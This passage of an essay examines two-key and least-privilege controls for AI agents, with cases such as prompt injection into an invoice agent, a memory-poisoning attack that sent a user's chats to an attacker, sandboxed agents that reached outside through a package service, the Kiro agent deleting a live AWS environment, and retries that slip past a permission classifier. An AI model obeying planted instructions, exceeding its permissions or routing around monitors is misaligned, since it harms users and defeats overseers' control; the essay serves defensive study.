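Garby and colleagues call the division into two models a "separation of duty", but that doesn't quite fit the definitions used for people. The planning model can order a payment to a supplier named in the user's request without the reading model. Only tasks that use outside data involve both, and even then the reading model supplies a value but doesn't have to approve anything.

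The policy check comes closest to a second key. A payment goes out only if the planner's program requests it and the policy permits it, much as the steel company's payments need approval from both the officer and the matching program. The check is useful because the attacker can't easily change the labels it relies on, which record where each value came from. If the attacker corrupts the recipient's address, the label still shows that the address came from an untrusted source.

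But the interpreter has access to every tool, runs the policies and keeps the labels. A bug in it, or an intruder who controls it, can defeat the check and call any tool without the planning model. So the policy works as a second key against a misled model but does not protect against a faulty interpreter.

A policy can also require approval from a second party. In one example from Nikolaou and colleagues, an agent needs the incident response team's approval before it cuts a computer off from the network. Their system, CaMeLoT, translates the planner's program into a map of every path it could take and checks the map before any tool runs. If some path disconnects the computer without seeking approval, the system reports that path and the planner can add the missing step. This check establishes only that the program will request approval, and the team's answer is known only when the program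 runs. The rule separates privilege only if the agent can't produce the approval itself.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta published its rule on 31 October 2025. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
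- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Email-Bot, as first described, has all three. Meta suggests several ways to break the attack by removing one of them. The bot could read only email from trusted senders, work in a test environment without private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients.

Despite its name, the Agents Rule of Two doesn't require two people, two keys or two agents. *Agents Rule of Two 与智能体安全设计原则*, a chapter in a Chinese handbook on agents, warns against reading it as a requirement that two agents approve every irreversible action. The name comes from a similar policy for the Chromium web browser.

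The rule most resembles mutually exclusive roles, which keep one employee from being both Buyer and Payer, except that it allows any pair of properties and forbids only the full set. It applies within a session, so it has the same weakness as run-time exclusion. An agent can read a malicious page in one session and handle private data in the next without breaking the rule, as long as nothing harmful carries over, which is not always the case. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also describes a real attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which a malicious document planted instructions in the app's long-term memory. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

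Meta says that an agent should not operate autonomously when a job needs all three properties and can't be split between sessions. At a minimum, the agent needs supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Human approval may serve as a second key if the software refuses to act without it, but merely watching the agent does not.

Meta's own examples make this distinction less clear. Meta classifies a travel assistant as having only A and B, but the assistant can make reservations and pay deposits once the user confirms them. In practice this agent has all three properties, and a person must approve each use of the third. So some designs that satisfy the rule are two-key designs, while others, such as the agent without private data, only remove a privilege, and the label AB doesn't show which kind a design is.

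An agent with only two of the properties can still do a lot of damage. One that reads suppliers' emails and the company's accounts but can't send anything could be misled into telling its user that a forged invoice is genuine. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

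### Permission rules for each tool call

Other systems keep an ordinary one-model agent and put a rule-checking program between it and its tools. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) surveys several of them. Progent lets developers program least-privilege limits and enforces them on each tool call. AgentSpec provides a small language for writing rules that apply while the agent runs. For the steel company, such a rule might let an agent use the payment tool only for listed suppliers and only up to $100,000 a day, the same limits the clerk has. A hidden instruction can still cause the model to request a larger payment, but the rule-checking program would block it.

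Writing the rules is harder than enforcing them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes whether a policy expresses what the user meant to delegate from whether the agent's actions obey it. Programs can reliably check the second but not the first, because users write in ordinary language and rarely define terms such as "sensitive" or "trusted". A language model can translate the request into rules, but the rules will contain any mistakes it makes in translation.

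Simpler methods have the same problem. One defense tested on AgentDojo has the model list the smallest set of tools a task needs before starting it. The model hasn't read anything untrusted at that point, so an attacker can't influence its choice. But the model can still choose the wrong tools, and if the task needs the payment tool, even the right choice leaves that tool available.

Agent providers also advise users to turn on tools only as needed, which is a manual form of least privilege. Like a clerk's daily limit, it works only while someone keeps it up to date.

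### Least agency and the official standards

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common security risks, issued its first list for AI agents in December 2025. The announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), presents the list as a new chapter after OWASP's earlier warnings about "excessive agency". The list introduces "least agency", which Aikido, a security software company, paraphrases as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks.

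Least privilege limits what an agent has permission to do, and least agency also limits how much it may do on its own initiative. For example, two agents may have the same permission to pay listed suppliers, but one pays each bill when an employee tells it to, while the other decides which bills to pay and when. The second has more autonomy. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes the danger as a system that is "working as designed" while taking steps a human would be unlikely to approve.

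Least agency doesn't by itself require separation of privilege. A company can reduce an agent's autonomy by giving it shorter tasks or a fixed list of steps, without requiring anyone's approval. Requiring a person's consent for large payments would also reduce its autonomy, and would be separation of privilege. Someone who reads that a company follows least agency can't tell which kind of limit it uses.

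NIST is preparing control overlays, which adapt its security controls to AI systems. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, with guidance, tailored from a standard baseline. NIST plans one overlay for single agents and another for multi-agent systems.

Neither had appeared by 20 October 2026, when NIST last updated its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. The only overlay text on the page was an annotated outline from January for predictive AI, a different use case. The update renamed the project because an executive order of 29 September tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

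It is too early to say which access controls NIST will adapt for agents. Its catalogue has separate entries for least privilege, separation of duties and dual authorization, and an overlay could include any of them. Dual authorization would matter most for a dangerous command, because it is the only one of the three that requires a second person's approval.

### How recent papers use the old terms

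Several papers on agents draw on the 1975 principles, with mixed accuracy. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) names Saltzer and Schroeder, lists their principles, and claims to realize separation of privilege through rules that forbid an agent to combine capabilities that are dangerous together. That is mutual exclusion, as in the Rule of Two. Such a rule bars the agent from the dangerous combination entirely, whereas separation of privilege would allow it once somebody else supplied the second key.

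*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also draws on the 1975 paper and uses least privilege correctly. Its other four principles are checking every request, protecting the checking software from tampering, controlling where information flows, and allowing for human error. None of the five is a two-key rule. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) includes separation of privilege among its foundations and distinguishes it from least privilege.

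| Work | Term | What it describes | Does the term fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* | Separation of privilege | A ban on combining dangerous capabilities | No, this is mutual exclusion |
| Garby and colleagues | Separation of duty | One model plans and acts, another reads untrusted data | No, the planner can act alone |
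| Jing | Separation of duties | A planner proposes, a gate approves, an executor acts and an auditor checks | Partly, since the gate's approval is also a second key |

Jing's executor runs an action only after the gate has approved its exact contents, and each approval can be used only once. The gate, like the matching program, is software, so it counts as a second party only if a program can be a party.

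Papers on privilege separation tend to be more accurate. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes privilege separation as a way to implement least privilege. *Parallax* (2026) credits OpenSSH and divides an agent into a reasoning process without privileges and an execution engine that has them. It says that an attacker who takes over the reasoning process still cannot execute anything. That is true of direct execution, but the attacker can still ask the engine to do whatever its rules permit.

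### When the job needs the dangerous permission

Suppose the steel company replaces its clerk with an agent that reads suppliers' invoices and pays them. Under least privilege, the agent can't open salary files, can pay only known suppliers and has a cap on its payments. But it must keep the payment tool, because paying is its job. If a known supplier's invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay $80,000 for steel that never arrived, the agent can obey without any extra permission, misusing a privilege it is supposed to have, as the bribed clerk did.

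Randori, an agent built by Garby and colleagues, can mark a particular piece of untrusted data as acceptable for a particular purpose, but it must decide this before it reads the data. In their experiment, Randori solved 36 of the 48 banking task runs with GPT-5.2. Across three models, it resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

In both failures, the user had told the agent to read a file and pay as it directed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a request for money. The researchers blocked this attack by taking away the agent's ability to accept untrusted data, but the number of solved runs on legitimate tasks fell from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. A rule that checks only where a payment request came from can't distinguish the real file from the forged one, because both arrive by the same route.

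Another system, TypeGuard, had similar trouble on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, solving 15 of 21 without policies and 8 with them. Its designers observed that many of the tasks involve information flows "that no secure policy would admit" and suggested asking the user to confirm.

Permissions can also turn out wider than the job requires. The AI agents that compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems in 2026 worked in sealed environments without direct internet access, but they could use a shared service to download software packages. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that this service could send internet requests for the agents and let agents in separate environments pass messages to each other. A narrower service would have followed least privilege more closely. But the agents needed packages, so some channel to the outside had to remain, and someone had to set its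 limits correctly.

An agent that lacks a permission can still influence how others use it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) considers an agent that drafts rules on who may use shared data but has no authority to put them into force. An authorized person adopts a harmful draft, and the rule takes effect with that person's authority. Similarly, an agent that only recommends payments could mislead the officer who makes them.

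OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, makes the related point that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions its holder has authority to take. The credential shows that the invoice agent may use the payment system, but the evidence that the company owes this supplier $80,000 is in the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record. A hidden instruction in the invoice can't alter those records unless the agent can also write to them.

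## 2025 to 2026: second approvals for what AI systems do

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a live system, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage affected Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their AWS spending, in one region of mainland China. Amazon accepts that the outage happened and involved an AI tool, but disputes the cause.

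### What failed at Amazon

According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarizes the newspaper's report, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer who ran them, so Kiro had the engineer's permissions. The engineer also didn't need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require. A senior employee said that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", and called such outages "entirely foreseeable".

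Amazon in effect blames a failure of least privilege, saying that a misconfigured role gave the engineer permissions the company hadn't intended. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company told the Financial Times that this was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

Both explanations can be true. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion, and a colleague with the power to refuse might have blocked it too. If the engineer's job never involves deleting a live environment, least privilege mattered more, because it would have removed the permission. If the job sometimes does, the engineer needed the permission, and only a second person's approval could have stopped a bad deletion. Amazon's review was internal, so outsiders can't tell which was the case.

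Amazon also called the AI's involvement a coincidence, because the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon is right that the same permissions would have allowed a manual deletion, but an engineer who asks an agent to fix a problem may not expect it to delete anything, as someone typing a deletion command would. By default, Kiro asks for authorization before it acts, which would have warned the engineer. Amazon did not make clear in its statements whether the engineer had kept that setting on.

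AWS then made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The company had diagnosed a failure of least privilege, and it responded partly with a two-person rule. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with blaming the user, but a second approver protects against mistakes by engineers as well as by AI agents.

It is unclear how strong Amazon's new rule is. The Stack pointed out that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If the peer approves only the engineer's access, an agent that the engineer then starts can delete whatever that access allows. A peer who had to approve each change would see the deletion before it happened. Anthropic's two-party rule for model weights also lets an employee work alone once admitted.

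The Financial Times also reported a second AWS outage that involved an AI tool. Amazon called that claim "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in the company.

Amazon's retail site had outages in March 2026. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day rule requiring two people to review any change to about 335 critical systems. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. Both accounts can be correct if the rule covers every change, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it.

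In one of these outages, which cost 6.3 million orders according to NDTV, someone released a change without going through the formal approval process. An approval doesn't work as a key if an engineer can skip it. In another incident, by Amazon's account, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A second reviewer who checked the advice against the same wiki might have agreed with it.

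### The user who clicks "approve"

Many agents ask their user for permission before they run a command. If the software enforces this, the command needs two keys, the agent's request and the user's approval. The rule protects against an agent that makes a mistake or obeys a hidden instruction. It doesn't protect against a dishonest user or a thief with the user's password, because either can usually run the same command without the agent. This arrangement isn't dual control, because only one person takes part.

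Users rarely refuse permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93 percent, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97 percent. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent of commands if 97 percent were safe.

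Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who coded with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. They gave the same commands to Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow an action. Anthropic published the totals and the figures for the two outcomes where the testers and the classifier disagreed. The other two figures can be found by subtraction.

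| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 89 percent. The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17 percent early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

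Anthropic sells the product and paid for the study. The testers had none of their own work at stake, so an engineer responsible for a live system might be more careful. The classifier's score is also incomplete without a false alarm rate, since a program that blocked everything would score 100 percent. In Anthropic's earlier test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work.

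Users do push back on larger decisions, rejecting 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some of them probably wanted a different approach and hadn't spotted any danger, but even they must have read the plan. One decision about a whole plan may therefore be a better second approval than fifty decisions about single commands, provided that the software holds the agent to the plan.

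Many users waive the second approval in advance. Anthropic found that 62 percent had either turned permission checks off at some point or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and The Decoder reports that users grant more autonomy as they gain experience. In these sessions the agent can act without a second approval, although the product still has an approval feature.

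### A classifier in the user's place

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for individual and team plans, which gives the second key to the classifier. It works as follows:

1. The software allows low-risk actions, such as reading a file, without any check.
2. It sends riskier actions to the classifier, along with the user's messages and the agent's earlier actions. It leaves out the agent's explanations and the documents the agent has read.
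3. The classifier makes a quick decision that leans toward blocking. If that decision is to block, it reconsiders the action more carefully.
4. If the classifier still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software asks the user.

The omissions in the second step make the keys more independent. The classifier never reads the agent's arguments, so they can't lead it to a bad decision, and an instruction hidden in a document can't reach it directly. The matching program in the steel company's payment system has a similar advantage, because the warehouse record it reads doesn't come from the clerk.

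The classifier has to judge whether the user meant to allow an action, and it missed 17 percent (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up some code as permission to overwrite the shared copy.

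The retries could also weaken the check. Suppose an agent tries three dangerous routes to the same result, and the classifier has an 11 percent chance of missing each one, as in the experiment. If the misses were independent, the chance that at least one route gets through before the software asks the user would be 1 − 0.89³, or about 30 percent. This is pessimistic because Anthropic instructs the agent to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. But a second key holder who can be asked repeatedly gives less protection than one whose first refusal is final.

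Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, which would include a deletion like Kiro's. The classifier is a second key only for the agent's actions, so a user can still run a refused command without the agent.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

Anthropic's classifier ran on one of the company's own models, as Claude Code normally does. Having another company's model do the review would make the keys more independent only to the extent that models from different companies make different mistakes.

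*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and those of 349 models to another set of 12,032. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time in the smaller group and 42 percent in the larger. If the models had picked among the wrong answers at random, the rates would have been 33 percent and 13 percent.

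Models from the same company agreed on more errors, as did models built on the same architecture. Accurate models also agreed on more errors than weak ones, even when they came from different companies. Choosing the two most accurate models for an important approval may therefore mean choosing two that make the same errors.

Some of the agreement may come from questions whose official answer is wrong, which good models would all "miss" in the same way. The study also measured whether two models made the same mistake when both were wrong, not how often both were wrong. Shared mistakes matter a lot for a reviewer that works out its own answer and compares it with the first model's, since it will approve a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges of other models in this way, the judges gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves,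 because they marked shared errors as correct.

Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research on different questions.

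If three forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and each pair's errors have a correlation of *r*, the error variance (a measure of the spread of errors) of their average forecast is (1 + 2*r*)/3 times that of a single forecaster. Averaging would cut the variance by 53 percent for three people with a correlation of 0.2, but by only 15 percent for three models with a correlation of 0.77.

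*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested joint failure in software more directly, using AI agents to write 48 versions of a program from the same specification. If the versions had failed independently, about 115 joint failures would have been expected, but the experiment produced 429, 3.7 times as many.

By the same arithmetic as for stolen keys, two approvers that each let through 1 percent of bad changes would together let through 0.01 percent if their errors were independent. If their errors coincided 3.7 times as often, the rate would be 0.037 percent, still 27 times lower than with one approver. The 3.7 ratio depends on the programs and tests in that experiment, so an actual pair of reviewers might do better or much worse.

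Most of the shared faults in the experiment came from a few weaknesses in the specification. When an instruction is ambiguous, agents from different companies may misread it in the same way, so changing the reviewer won't help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, likewise argues that groups of models can reduce failures that the specification allows a reviewer to notice, but can't correct the specification.

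That paper also recommends measuring how often the builder and the reviewer fail together, and repeating the measurement whenever either model changes. Otherwise, a company could replace its reviewer with a newer, more accurate model and not notice that its keys had become less independent.

### What a fallible reviewer adds

A second reviewer whose errors correlate with the first's still adds protection if it stops any bad action that the first let through.

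Builder, Defender, Breaker cites two studies that support this. In an experiment by Ron and colleagues, apparently the same one with the 48 versions, having three versions vote cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In work by Nogueira and colleagues, combining models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models failed independently. The improvement depended more on which models they combined than on the programming language or the prompts.

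Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7 percent of the errors. One such review and one by a model from another company found 56.7 percent, so the mixed pair missed about a quarter fewer errors.

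The gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, and a cheaper outside model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Song is the only author, and some of the records were unreliable. He excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. The result is suggestive, but too weak for a company to base an important control on.

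Anthropic's experiment shows that a second approver adds little if it catches few dangerous commands, even when its errors differ from the first's. If the testers and the classifier had failed independently, about 100 of the 1,053 dangerous commands would have gotten past both. The actual number was 110, so their misses were close to independent. But the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 percent with the classifier alone to 89.6 percent, and every action would have needed a click. Adding the classifier to the testers would have raised it from 13.6 percent to 89.6 percent.

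The rule for combining reviewers' decisions also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on legal questions. When models answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, less often than the best single model (90.5 percent), although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

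Mistaken models can outvote a correct one, but under a two-key rule any key holder can block a decision. If the system accepted an answer only when all 15 models gave it, a wrong answer could get through on at most 1.6 percent of the questions. But a single model's mistake would hold up a question the others got right, and someone would have to settle it. A company that wants two models to approve an agent's payments therefore has to decide who handles the payments on which they disagree. If that person is a tired employee who approves 97 percent of prompts, much of the benefit is lost.

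### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces from a street camera with a database. The organization using the software may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

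The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as a gate that compares a traveler with their passport. It also doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. A national parliament can therefore exempt its police by passing a law, even though a false match in these fields can lead to someone being detained.

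The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed it to 2 December 2027. Organizations can follow it voluntarily until then.

The arrangement is best described as dual control in which both people must also review the evidence, a duty that the payment-card definition of dual control does not include. The software produces the match and two people check it separately, so neither reviews the other's work and neither can confirm the match alone.

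The Act's preamble makes the rule easier to meet. The two people may work for the same organization, and one of them may be the person operating the system. It may be enough for the system to log their separate verifications automatically, although a record of two clicks doesn't show that either person looked carefully.

The two officers may also make the same mistake. Identification software searches for the most similar face, so a false match often looks like the person in the picture. If both officers compare the same blurred image with the same photograph, the resemblance can mislead both. An officer who checked something else, such as whether the suspect was in the city that day, would give a more independent second approval, but Article 14(5) doesn't require that.

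### One human or two

For other high-risk AI systems, Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, override its output and stop it, but it doesn't require two people. This is closer to the usual meaning of "a human in the loop", that a person takes part in an automated process at some point. The phrase doesn't specify how many people take part, what they check or whether the system waits for them. In that loose sense, AWS had a human in the loop in December 2025, because an engineer had started Kiro.

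On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment rules out leaving that decision to a machine, but it doesn't require a second person to approve it. The US system, in which the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, satisfies the commitment.

The two-person rule for missile crews applies at a different stage, when they carry out the president's order. The Lima commitment is more like least privilege applied to machines, because it denies them one power entirely without specifying how people should divide it.

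Neither rule implies the other. A launch system that required two independent computers to agree, with no person involved, would satisfy separation of privilege but break the Lima commitment. A system that let a single leader launch by pressing one button would satisfy the commitment but not separation of privilege. Human control also doesn't guarantee independent judgment. A leader might decide to launch because of an attack warning that software had generated and nobody else had checked, so one false warning could be enough to cause a launch.
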